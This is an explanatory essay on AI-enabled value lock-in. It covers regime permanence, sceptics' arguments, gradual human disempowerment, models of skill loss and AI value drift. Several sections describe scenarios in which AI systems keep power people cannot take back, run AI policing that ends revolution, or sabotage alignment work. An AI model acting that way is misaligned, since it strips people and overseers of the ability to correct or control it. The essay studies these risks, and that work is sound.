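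An infinite average duration doesn't mean that a regime is likely to last long. A regime with a 50% chance of falling in every term would also have an infinite average, but only about one in 131,000 such regimes would last 17 terms. The survival percentages are more informative, and they show that a regime can be certain to end and still last for most of the future. If civilisation has a billion years left and the risk stays at 10% per term, about one regime in fifteen would complete 26 terms, or 670 million years. If each regime that fell gave way to another with the same odds, it would take about fifteen attempts on average to produce one that lasted that long, and most of the failed attempts would take up very little of the billion years.

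When the risk halves every term, the chances of falling in all future terms add up to only 20%, and about 81% of regimes never fall. According to the Forethought footnotes, a regime has a chance of lasting forever only if its hazard rate, the yearly risk of falling, drops faster than 1/t, where t is the time since its founding. A steady 10% risk per term narrowly fails this condition. Each term is twice as long as the last, so the yearly risk only halves each time the regime's age roughly doubles, which is about as fast as 1/t.

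The doubling is a strong assumption. The seventeenth term lasts about 655,000 years, so to face only a 10% risk in it, a regime must have cut its yearly chance of falling to about one in six million. Any danger that it can't reduce will eventually break the pattern. A one-in-a-million yearly chance that the rulers change their minds hardly matters in the early terms, but it alone would give the regime a 48% chance of falling in the seventeenth term and a 73% chance in the eighteenth. So while such a risk remains, escape velocity could extend a regime's security from ten years to hundreds of thousands, but probably not much further.

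Rule can grow in scope as well as duration. A group might at first secure only its own position and decide later which laws to make permanent, or the whole world might agree on a few minimal moral norms that gradually grew into a much fuller code. The point of no return could therefore come before the technology for permanent control exists, and MacAskill thinks it is probably already possible to reach escape velocity. His example is the American founders, who wrote liberal values into a constitution but had no way of enforcing it forever. Those values have survived in recognisable form for about 250 years and gained power. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AGI-enforced institutions on the same values, the founders will have influenced the very long-term future.

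Rulers also have a reason to extend every term. Power helps them protect whatever they value, and rivals want that power too. Even a well-meaning government might think it reckless to leave fascists a chance to take over.

In a companion essay for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless people reauthorise them. He quotes Thomas Jefferson's view that every constitution "naturally expires at the end of 19 years", and points to Intelsat, the international satellite project, whose interim agreements helped persuade other countries to join the United States. But expiry dates only help if someone other than the incumbents controls the renewal, and a government close to being able to extend its rule indefinitely could use the years before the expiry date to secure the vote.

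### How much depends on an intelligence explosion

In an intelligence explosion, AI takes over the work of improving AI, and progress becomes enormously faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* observes that a time of such enormous change could also let regimes entrench themselves. MacAskill assumes that AGI is at least reasonably likely within the lifetimes of people alive today and that it will drive explosive technological development. When he wrote, forecasters on Metaculus gave AGI, by one definition, a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100.

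AGI could make permanently enforced institutions possible even without an explosion. MacAskill thinks an explosion is more likely than not, and it is his main reason for expecting one country or coalition to become dominant. If capabilities grow at an ever-increasing rate, a small lead can soon become decisive. An explosion would also give governments a defensible reason to build mass surveillance, since new technologies could put biological weapons within many people's reach. Radical life extension and space settlement would arrive within the same few decades. If progress were slower, these technologies would arrive further apart, rivals would have longer to catch up, and the public could resist them one at a time. Permanent rule would still be possible, but there would be much less reason to expect it this century.

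*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, mainly emphasizes two mechanisms for lock-in, AGI-enforced institutions and the division of space. MacAskill and Assadi consider lock-in at least as likely as extinction this century.

MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value, meaning how widely its possible values are spread, will fall by about a third this century. If three independent and equally important events were going to decide how good the future is, learning the outcome of one would remove a third of the variance. So he expects this century to settle about as much as one of those events would. The figure is a judgement rather than a calculation, and it leaves about two-thirds of the variance to be resolved in later centuries.

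To answer the sceptics fully, he also needs to show that people can predict how good or bad an effect will be, which they may not be able to do even if it lasts. Immortal rulers, for example, might become wiser because they had to live with their mistakes, or they might become more stubborn. His argument is stronger for dictatorship, because he thinks the people most likely to seize control of the world are also more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic.

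## The case that every regime eventually ends

The arguments for permanence try to rule out each way a regime could fall. If rulers need not die, officials need not defect and rivals cannot attack, few threats seem to remain. Sceptics think there will always be some threat, and they point to decay, competition, evolution and aliens. Their arguments vary in how much they prove. It is easier to show that a regime could change than that it probably will within a definite time, and neither shows that people would be freer afterwards.

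### Immortal things that decay

Hanson notes that firms and nations are roughly immortal and still change, though one could reply that they change because people run them. His software example is harder to dismiss, because anyone can keep copying a program exactly, forever. Yet he observes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that programs often change their values and consistently rot.

*Will World Government Rot?* by Robin Hanson suggests that a world government could decay the way software does. Programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines and customers, usually haphazardly. Parts that used to be separate come to depend on one another, so each change becomes harder, and eventually the owners replace the program. Legal systems become tangled in the same way, though rulers sometimes simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Older firms grow more slowly than young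 ones, and empires rise and fall. Ecosystems and industries with many competing firms, however, tend to keep improving. Hanson worries that a world government would be more like an ageing firm, because it would have no competitors. He doesn't claim to have proved this, and he ends by asking whether keeping such a government simple and modular would be enough to prevent decay.

Software degrades because people keep modifying it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a fearful institution might reload its original AI systems and halt technical change, which would leave it little to modify. It would become technologically backward, but that would end it only if somebody else could exploit the weakness.

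Systems also become more rigid as they rot. In Hanson's account, an old program changes less and less until a new one replaces it, and a declining firm or empire likewise loses ground to competitors. A world government would decay because it had no competitors, but it would also have none to replace it, so it might go on decaying for a very long time.

Hanson himself says in *Beware Competent World Govt* that a world government of any existing type probably wouldn't last long, but he fears a more competent one. It might use futarchy, his proposal that people set measurable goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. If its goal were to survive as long as possible while pleasing its residents, it might suppress every rival while the population shrank comfortably towards extinction. It would then be permanent, because it would last as long as its civilisation did.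 Hanson also suggests in *Dangers of Competent Governance* that weak government may be a big reason why there was so much competition in the past. If so, the fall of past regimes is weaker evidence of how long a competent one would last.

### Whether anyone could rule the whole world

Hanson doubts that a single power will take over. He thinks MacAskill's takeover scenario depends on "foom", in which one AI system quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity combined. He argues that immortality alone wouldn't let anybody win, because many immortals could keep competing with one another. He notes that until recently people thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete all the time.

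Karnofsky, a proponent of the lock-in argument, partly agrees. In his Cold Takes post, he writes that competition between societies is the cause of change that technology seems least likely to remove, since governments of digital people could still attack each other. He says he is "far from confident" in his thinking about lock-in. His wider case for the importance of this century doesn't depend on lock-in, because the century could still be the last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very different.

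But Karnofsky can also see how competition might end. One power might gain a decisive lead in AI, or the major powers might see that coming and agree to divide up the galaxy instead.

The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, objects that *AGI and Lock-in* requires the great powers to agree on a common institution, which he considers close to assuming world peace. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that AI could make agreement easier. Rivals often fail to compromise because neither can trust the other to keep the agreement. If they could jointly build an AI system with the goal of upholding the compromise, and give it enough military power to do so, they would no longer have to rely on each other's promises, though they would still have to trust the system and the engineers on both sides who built it.

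Schliesser also argues that institutions can keep a society's values diverse. MacAskill compares the present to China's Hundred Schools of Thought, when many philosophies competed before the culture became fixed. Schliesser replies that this era is also known as the Warring States period, and that diversity of values benefits from the absence of an empire but doesn't require constant war. Max Weber attributed such diversity to the division of labour, and Plato to the varied passions that flourish in democracies. Technology doesn't inherently make values uniform either. Writing preserved old ideas for thousands of years, but it also led to a great many new ones.

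This is a good argument that people could keep the future open if they built the right institutions, but it gives much less reason to think that a closed regime would fall once it existed. The Warring States period ended when one state, Qin, conquered the others, so lock-in might not need an agreement. Diverse societies would also have to survive every later attempt to take them over. MacAskill argues that people may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which he calls the lock-in paradox. Hanson objects that a central power strong enough to limit competition could itself freeze values, and he expects that to happen much sooner than it would through competition alone.

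### Rivals from other stars

Even a power that ruled all of Earth might eventually meet aliens. Hanson's figure of roughly a billion years fits the model in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). The model assumes that advanced life appears only after several "hard steps", each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, doubling the available time makes success 2⁶, or 64, times as likely.

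Most advanced life should therefore appear late, on planets that stay habitable for a very long time. On most assumptions, more than 99% of it should appear after today, which makes humanity look strangely early. Hanson and his co-authors explain this earliness by supposing that some civilisations expand through space and prevent new ones from arising wherever they go. A civilisation that sees an apparently empty universe must then have arisen before the expanding ones filled it.

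"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" uses Earth's history to estimate the number of hard steps, the unlikely events needed for advanced life to evolve. It uses the date humanity appeared to estimate how often expanding civilisations arise. It infers that these civilisations expand at a large fraction of the speed of light, because slower ones would probably be visible in the sky. On these estimates, such civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and humanity's descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

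*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) describes a survey for galaxies where a civilisation had turned much of the starlight into waste heat. The survey found no obvious cases, which suggests that such highly visible civilisations are rare or absent. This is only weak evidence against Hanson's model, because the civilisations in that model expand so fast that we would usually see them only shortly before they arrived.

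Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect billions of years to pass before anyone on Earth sees another civilisation. Even a wait of 200 million years would be roughly as long as mammals have existed. A civilisation could also meet aliens without losing to them. In Hanson's simulations, expanding civilisations stop where they meet. If territory is easier to defend than to take, each side could keep its values indefinitely.

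Finnveden et al. cite a prediction that in about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will prevent anyone from travelling beyond a few dozen nearby galaxies. An institution that controlled all of those galaxies by then would never face outside interference again. So aliens are a reason to doubt that a regime on Earth would last forever, but a poor reason to expect it to end within the next hundred million years.

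### Subjects who evolve

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks a regime's own subjects would undermine it much sooner. In the forum discussion *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, he argues that as long as people reproduce with mutation, recombination and selection, any trait that helps them have more children under the regime will spread. A million years is about 40,000 human generations, plenty of time for subjects to become better at resisting or subverting control. The ruling families would change too, because each heir gets a random mix of genes and exceptional parents tend to have less exceptional children.

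Miller sees a dilemma in putting an AI in charge. If its values and priorities are fixed, it will be unable to adapt, like a cheetah that can't keep up with gazelles' new ways of escaping, and its subjects will eventually find a trick that works against it. If its values can change, it may adapt faster than its subjects do, but its goals won't be permanent.

This dilemma conflates goals with methods. The cheetah needs a new way of hunting, but it wouldn't help to stop wanting gazelles. An immune system makes new antibodies against new germs but keeps doing the same job. A regime could likewise revise its tactics every day while always aiming to stay in power. Miller praises the Chinese Communist Party for its adaptability, from Mao's central control of the economy to Deng's liberalisation and Xi's nationalism, but another commenter replies that the party's "underlying logic of unlimited power"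 has stayed the same. For the dilemma to hold, Miller would have to show that an AI can't keep learning new methods without its goals eventually shifting. That may be true, but it depends on how AI systems learn, and evolution among their subjects doesn't settle it.

The AI might also change its methods in hours, whereas human evolution takes generations. One commenter suggests that humans already adapt too quickly for other mammals to be serious evolutionary competitors, and that AI could leave humans just as far behind.

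A regime could also control reproduction. A commenter called Jackson imagines one that sterilises the population and then decides who may have children, or that genetically engineers people to be docile. Selection would then favour obedience, as it did when people bred dogs from wolves. Miller objects that a regime that could automate everything would have no use for docile humans. When someone else suggests that factory farming is a global totalitarian state for animals, Miller answers that people will eventually find ways to grow meat without them. By the same reasoning, he says, an AI that exploited humans would eventually find something more efficient and might stop raising them at all. The oppression would then end in human extinction.

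Jackson also compares a regime to a body. Multicellular organisms have kept their cells under control for several hundred million years, even though some cells rebel and become cancerous, and this doesn't seem to have become any harder. But individual bodies often lose that control. Hanson and colleagues note that about 40% of people develop cancer, typically after six or seven unlikely mutations, and that the risk grows as a power of time. Animals have survived as a group because each new body starts from a single cell, and tumours nearly always die with their hosts. A world government that simply grew older would be like a single body, with rebellions becoming more likely over time. To be like the whole line of animals, it would have to keep restarting from a clean copy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose this for AI officials, but a regime couldn't do it as easily with the people it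 governed.

Miller gives good reasons to think that people would keep changing under any regime that let them reproduce freely. They would be likely to escape only if the regime failed to keep up with these changes.

### Futures that nobody chose

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, questions whether humanity has any control over its future that it could lose. In a forum post, he observes that nobody ten thousand years ago decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that slavery would become common. He argues that no generation really gets to choose the future while competition remains strong or there is a lot of random drift.

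In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson argues that descendants have always changed their values, even when their ancestors disapproved, and have eventually become powerful enough to win most conflicts with those ancestors. He regards AI systems as humanity's descendants and expects them to do the same. Preventing this, he argues, would take "unprecedented powers over descendants".

Advocates of the lock-in argument can accept nearly all of this. Founders who chose the goals of every future official would have just the powers that Hanson calls unprecedented, and a world government could suppress the competition that Garfinkel describes. In the podcast interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel says that states seem to have a half-life. Ancient Egypt, for example, was dominant for thousands of years, but its culture has little influence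 today. He allows that values written into software might be much more stable than past institutions. He is less sure that anything people do now would still matter by then, especially if the change is gradual.

Garfinkel's view also changes what people should fear losing. According to one reply to his post, humanity could lose the potential to control its future even if it has never had control. According to another, AI may be both the first and the last opportunity to take control. Garfinkel lists a missed opportunity as one version of the worry. Another is that individuals will have unusually little influence over their own lives. His example of this second version is *The Matrix*, a film in which machines keep people in a simulated world. Those people may have about as much control over the long-run future as hunter-gatherers did, but far less over their own lives.

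If nobody controls the future, competition may lead to one that almost nobody wants. Guive Assadi calls this an "evolutionary future" in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* and illustrates it with agriculture. Farmers got more food from the same land, so their populations grew and they tended to win fights with hunter-gatherers, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. Assadi thinks that only a world government, strong international coordination or a strong advantage for defenders could prevent such a future. Those are also the main conditions that would let a regime or a set of values last. A sceptic who expects competition to bring down tyrants therefore has to accept that it might also produce something worse.

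Competition might also stop producing change. Assadi points out that if technology eventually stagnates, the same practices could remain advantageous indefinitely. Karnofsky describes a galaxy filled with the most productive and aggressive digital beings, who do little except compete for resources. Assadi also mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's even bleaker scenario, in which digital minds lose consciousness because it doesn't help them compete. Such a future could be as hard to leave as a dictatorship, even though nobody imposed it.

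Even if every regime eventually falls, people might be free for very little of the future. Karnofsky notes that an open society keeps getting new chances to lock itself in, whereas a society that chooses lock-in for even a few years might never open up again. Suppose an open society has a 0.1% chance per century of falling under a closed regime, so that it lasts 100,000 years on average. Suppose also that closed regimes always end and give way to open societies, but last 10 million years on average. The world would then be under closed regimes about 99% of the time.

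That calculation is optimistic because it assumes that every collapse restores an open society. The AI systems in charge might instead drift towards new aims that people liked no better, or lose power to other AI systems. Alien conquerors would have no obvious reason to give humans a say. People would regain their influence only if they had some power of their own when the regime fell, or if its successor wanted to restore that influence.

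## Whether humans could regain influence once AI has replaced them

People could lose their influence without a coup, and then have no ruler to overthrow. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen because governments and markets stopped needing people. States and economies have served people fairly well so far, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit et al. think it may matter more that states and economies also depend on human work, taxes and cooperation. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it. AI that did the work better and more cheaply would end it, even if no AI system sought power and no single advance was dramatic.

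### An economy, a culture and a state without people

In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and workers have received about 60% of economic output for more than a century. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so firms make those things. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. AI that could do nearly all mental work would leave them without other tasks to move to. A firm that had people check every decision would lose business to one that let AI decide, and few people would spend years training for a job that AI was about to take.

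People might live well on dividends or state benefits while nearly all economic activity served the AI systems' own operations. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people can't afford necessities even though the economy looks rich.

Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined its followers usually died out when their community failed, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems could create, spread and consume ideas, such an ideology could flourish while its human followers suffered. Kulveit et al. see a small early example in Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring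 out a similar character in other companies' models. Human culture might still thrive in such a world. Many Indigenous cultures in North America now produce more elaborate art and have wider connections than before, but they have little influence over the states around them.

Governments have needed taxpayers as well as officials and soldiers. Rentier states, which live mainly on oil or similar income, need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would similarly need its citizens less and might be less responsive to them. Its obedient AI police might also detect protests before they grew. Elections could continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI to choose laws, draft them and even interpret existing ones.

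*Position* (2026) makes the same comparison with oil states and argues that governments should tax AI use before they lose the incentive to do so. It goes too far in describing most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman share oil money widely but give citizens little political say, which is closer to relative disempowerment.

### Why the loss might be permanent

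Relying on the state to restrain a harmful economy could leave people with less influence over the state. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it prevents poverty, but people who used to fund the state now depend on it, which gives it leverage over them. Asking the state to protect people from harmful AI content likewise gives it more power over what they think. Meanwhile, companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising for further automation. A country that refused to automate would fall behind economically, so the strongest economies might end up in the countries whose people had the least influence.

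Kulveit and colleagues describe the outcome as "global and permanent" in their summary and "effectively irreversible" in their abstract. In their conclusion, they warn more cautiously that people may end up unable to recover. One reason is that even terrible past regimes needed people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A regime that ran on AI would not have that weakness. AI policing would also remove revolution as a last resort, and anyone who restored human control unilaterally would be at a competitive disadvantage. People might not even recognise what had gone wrong, because the culture and institutions they used to judge it would also have changed. If people became too poor to survive and went extinct, the loss would be permanent.

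Each of these is a reason to expect a familiar remedy to fail, but none shows that the chance of recovery would fall to zero and stay there. If people had even a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of organising to take back control, they would have a 50% chance of doing so within about 700 years. The argument from competition also wouldn't apply to a dominant world government, which could put people back in charge without being outcompeted, if it wanted to. Kulveit et al. don't say how much influence people would have to lose before recovery became impossible, and they list such tipping points as an open research question. They think people can still prevent the process, though they know of no concrete plan that would.

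### Comfort without power

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov gives a different reason for expecting the loss to last. He imagines AI systems so advanced that they have no use for people, and so no reason to exploit them as farmers exploit animals. These systems could keep people in great comfort with a tiny fraction of their resources, so they would need only slight goodwill to do it. Most humans probably wouldn't let an intelligent octopus civilisation die out if they could save it safely and with little effort, and Nesov thinks training on human writing, or partly successful alignment, might give AI systems a similar attitude towards us.

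The AI systems could easily solve almost any other human problem, but sharing power would require them to give up matter and energy, which they cared about and which would be the only things still scarce. Without a large share of these resources, people could never grow into minds as powerful as the AI systems in charge. Nesov estimates that about four billion galaxies are within reach, of which humanity would get a tiny fraction. So AI systems might care enough about people to keep them comfortable but not enough to give them real influence. He also assumes that these systems could keep their own values and those of their descendants from drifting, so the arrangement would last indefinitely.

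A commenter calls this balance very fragile, because people would die out if the AI systems cared slightly less about them, and the systems would share power if they cared slightly more. Another commenter observes that a billionaire could easily spare you a few dollars but doesn't. A defender of the post accepts that the argument needs at least minimal alignment, and adds that a stingy superintelligence could let everyone now alive die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives.

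The balance may be less fragile than the first commenter suggests. Humans spend a little on saving endangered species without giving them a share in government, so there seems to be a fairly wide range of goodwill between neglect and equality. But the loss would be permanent only if the AI systems stayed within that range. If they came to care more about people, they might return some of the galaxies.

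Nesov thinks people could still secure a larger share before AI systems have an overwhelming advantage. The period before then might last decades, because the first AGIs might be afraid to build a superintelligence they didn't know how to align. One commenter finds this unlikely and expects any real AGI to want faster progress.

### Models of a point of no return

Two papers from 2026 try to calculate when people would lose too much ability to recover. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model H, the share of a skill that people still have, and D, the share of the work that they delegate to AI. Skill changes at the rate

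α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

The first part is learning, at rate α, and the second is forgetting, at rate β. People learn only from work they do themselves, so learning stops if they delegate everything. They also learn slowly when they have little skill, because new skills build on old ones. The small number ε, usually 0.01, lets them start learning again even with no skill. In a second equation, delegation rises whenever the AI is better than the people, and rises faster if others are delegating too.

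Park et al. simulated 100 people using AI of different abilities and found that skill collapsed as the AI approached the level of a human expert.

| AI ability (expert = 1) | Share of skill people keep |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | more than 80% |
| 0.85 | 59% |
| 0.90 | 16% |
| 0.95 | 4.5% |

The estimated threshold for collapse is about 0.85, and changing the assumptions moves it between roughly 0.82 and 0.92. This threshold appears only in the simulation, where random variation pushes some people into depending on AI and others follow. In the equations alone, a self-reliant society stays stable until AI fully matches the experts.

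With AI at 0.90, making people do 20% of their work without it raises their remaining skill from 0.159 to 0.305. This 92% gain is the paper's headline result, but it still leaves people with less than a third of their full skill. People have to do 40% of their work without AI to reach 0.528, just above the 0.5 that Park et al. treat as resilient.

The irreversibility comes from the assumption that learning requires existing skill. If ε is zero, people who have completely lost a skill can never relearn it, even if the AI disappears. If ε is 0.01 and α is 0.05, as in the paper's own example, they can relearn it. They regain only 0.0005 of the skill in the first time step, but by the time they are halfway back they are learning about 25 times as fast. Solving the equation shows that they reach half skill in about 92 steps. Park and colleagues give 78 steps in one place and about 2,000 in another,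 and the larger figure ignores this acceleration. If people also forget at a rate of 0.05, they lose 99% of a skill in about 92 steps of delegating everything. So in the model, people who stop delegating can recover on roughly the same timescale as the original loss. They stay dependent mainly because the AI is still better than they are, so they never start practising.

The evidence that people forget skills is better than the evidence for a threshold. In one study that Park et al. use, experienced doctors who had worked with AI for 12 weeks became 21% less successful at finding precancerous growths without it. In another, students who had used GPT-4 freely scored 17% lower in an exam without it, while students whose AI tutor gave only hints did not score lower. These studies show that skills fade and that practice protects them, but not that people can't relearn lost skills. Park et al.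 call the threshold "a model-derived hypothesis". By their measure, GPT-4 had already crossed it in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in 2025. If the threshold is real, the collapse should already be under way in the skills that people delegate most.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models how institutions come to depend on AI. A government agency that is always responding to the latest crisis loses the analysts who could question an AI system's advice, so it delegates more to the system. In the simulation, institutions pass the point of no return after about 18 years, or 25 years if people have formal ways to challenge AI decisions.

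Sahoo's printed equation for human capacity subtracts 8% a year for full delegation and another 9% for disuse, and has no term that lets capacity grow. An institution that suffered both losses for 18 years would have about 3.5% of its capacity left. Even if it then took back every decision, its capacity would stay at 3.5%. The equation therefore assumes irreversibility instead of explaining it. Sahoo also reports that capacity recovers under the most ambitious reforms, a result this equation cannot produce.

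People might keep their influence even if they did lose their skills. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that people can lose it at one level while keeping it at a higher one. A city council doesn't need to know how to purify water as long as it can replace the company that does. Similarly, people who had forgotten how to run power stations could still decide what the stations were for, if whoever ran them obeyed.

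### The case for recovery

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the fullest case that people would keep this higher level of control. People would stop earning wages, but some of them would still own companies, land and computers, and could have AI systems invest for them. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to human owners. If they did earn wages, competition between easily copied workers might drive their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form through which AI systems could hold wealth, similarly argues that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It adds that taxes may reduce work by AI systems less than work by people, since AI systems may not want leisure.

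Wealthy humans would also decide which culture sold. Davidson expects people who fell for harmful AI content to visibly do badly, and others to copy those who were flourishing. He agrees that states might neglect citizens whose work had no value, but thinks this would leave power with a few owners, executives and officials. He doesn't see why a few dozen leaders with truthful AI advisers to warn them would compete so fiercely that they lost control themselves. He guesses that, if alignment is solved, everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

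If he is right, humanity as a species would keep some influence, but most people would not. They could regain it only if the few in power allowed it or lost that power.

Defenders of *Gradual Disempowerment* reply that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Someone who lives entirely on dividends couldn't earn back lost savings the way a worker can. They also doubt that formal authority guarantees real power. British officials collect taxes in the king's name, yet he has little say over how the government spends them. If a government's AI systems were loyal to the institution rather than to any particular person, a president might end up in the same position. And if AI systems produced nearly all culture, they would shape what rich people wanted to buy.

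Sceptics answer that kings knew they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war to keep his and was executed, which is more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual one. But the English monarchy later regained some of its power. Parliament invited Charles I's son back as king in 1660, and he had to accept tighter limits on his power. He couldn't have taken the throne by force, so his return depended on those in power wanting a king.

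Davidson also argues that a gradual process gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* requires AI systems that are misaligned enough to neglect human interests but not enough to seize power, and he doubts that this state would last. Millions of AI systems, thinking more than 100 times as fast as humans, would be working on alignment for years. He thinks they would probably either make progress or sabotage the work, and sabotage would be the more familiar danger of AI systems that seek power. But he allows that they might care too little about alignment to do either, and that the partial misalignment might then persist.

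He also makes the strongest case he can for everyone losing power, and finds it more convincing than he expected. The case depends largely on people's attitudes. In this scenario, hundreds of companies sell AI products, and customers prefer the ones that flatter them and play down the danger. People come to think it is fine, or even good, for AI systems to spend resources on projects of their own. Those who disagree use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. People could reverse course for a long time, but fewer and fewer of them would want to.

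Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people rarely accept such changes quietly. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes feedback that makes the problem worse but hardly any that would slow it down. When machines threatened their livelihoods, English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike over AI. Jedlička expects that workers who lose their jobs to AI will organise against those who profit from it, and that countries will follow different paths, some of which might reverse.

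This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth or happen everywhere at once, but a weaker reason to expect recovery afterwards. The machine-breakers had little lasting success even though employers still needed workers, and a strike only works if someone needs the strikers' labour. Differences between countries may matter more. A country whose people still ran their own institutions would preserve the skills others needed to rebuild theirs, and give them an example to follow. But it would have to survive competition with countries that had automated everything.

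### Whether anyone could undo it

If the AI systems still obey the people who own or command them, regaining human influence is physically possible and might take little more than an order. Leaders could tell the systems to teach people lost skills, return some decisions to humans and obey the results of elections. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegation isn't permanent while people still have effective rights to decide, alternatives to the AI systems and institutions that can change the arrangement. Leaders might still refuse to give the order because they fear losing to their rivals, and the public might be unable to force them. A treaty between the rivals or a new generation of leaders could remove that obstacle. Unless something kept the leaders' motives the same forever, the loss of influence would be durable at most.

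There may also be nobody in charge. Chin and colleagues note that people can lose control without AI gaining it. Each AI system might faithfully serve one company or agency while their combined effects took society in a direction nobody had chosen. People would have no ruler to bargain with or overthrow, and would need to change thousands of organisations at about the same time. But no one would be defending the system as a whole, so a large enough movement might succeed if it started before AI police could stop it.

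If the AI systems have aims of their own, people can no longer order them to give influence back. Bales uses "power" to mean things, such as money, that help with many different goals. AI systems with almost any ambitious goal would therefore have a reason to keep the power they had gained. People might desperately want their influence back but have no way to take it, and the AI systems would have no motive to return it, even though they could at any time. Ordinary politics couldn't end this arrangement. It would end only if the AI systems lost their power or their goals changed.

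Regaining influence becomes physically impossible much later, if at all. Human extinction would rule it out completely. If AI systems spread to galaxies too distant for people ever to reach, people could never gain influence over most of the universe, although the AI systems could still give them back the Earth.

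## Whether AI systems can learn and still keep the same values

An AI-run order that nobody could overthrow might still change from within if the values of the systems running it changed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a determined institution could probably prevent this. Miller's dilemma implies that it couldn't, because an AI flexible enough to survive would not keep its goals. The two positions differ on how learning affects an AI system's values. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 offer some evidence on this, but they used models that nobody designed to stay the same for centuries.

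### How learning can change a goal

Error correction doesn't protect an AI system's aims from what the system learns. Suppose a regime tells an AI governor to keep the peace, and the governor learns from thousands of cases that early arrests prevent riots. At first it arrests people who are planning violence. Thirty years later it arrests anyone who complains, even where there is no danger of a riot. Error correction wouldn't prevent this, because the change came from learning and not from corrupted data: the rule of arresting people early gradually replaced the goal it was supposed to serve.

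Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, lists hunger, ageing, social pressure, and new information and arguments among the reasons people's values change. Designers could probably build an AI system that was unaffected by hunger, ageing or social pressure, but it would still have to respond to new information in order to govern.

In the paper's forum discussion, Finnveden agreed that most of the proposed safeguards against drift would be unnecessary if designers could keep an AI system's values in a separate file. But even that might not be enough, because the file would have to state the goal in concepts, and the system's understanding of those concepts would keep changing. If a king in 1600 had owned an AI system, he might have given it the permanent goal of keeping his subjects' four humours in balance, because doctors then believed that health depended on the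 proportions of blood, phlegm and two kinds of bile. Eventually the system would have learned that health doesn't work like that. It might then have decided that the king really wanted healthy subjects, carried on draining their blood to reach the traditional proportions, or concluded that it had nothing left to do. The file would still be intact, but its contents wouldn't determine which of these the system should choose. Researchers call this an ontological crisis, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman regard it as an especially difficult kind of drift.

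The institution could restart a stored copy of the king's mind and ask him. But he would have to learn modern medicine before he could answer, and learning it might change what he wanted. Whether that change counts as drift depends on his original goal. He would gladly give up the theory of humours if his goal was health, but would see that as a betrayal if he held the theory sacred.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution with complicated values could have a central group of judges interpret them. Its other AI systems would all try to do what the judges wanted and ask when unsure. Systems in different places would be less likely to develop rival versions of the values and fight over them, but any mistake by the judges would spread to all the other systems. The paper recommends having several judges settle their disagreements before anyone acts, which helps only if at least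 one of them notices the mistake.

### A wrong argument that convinces everyone

In the same discussion, the computer scientist Wei Dai described a mistake that none of the judges would notice. He imagines a civilisation that has locked in hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering ultimately matter. It makes "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems then finds an argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but the system accepts it because of a flaw in its reasoning. Other minds throughout the civilisation have the same flaw, so they accept the argument too and start making something that no longer serves their original goal, while still believing that they are maximising pleasure.

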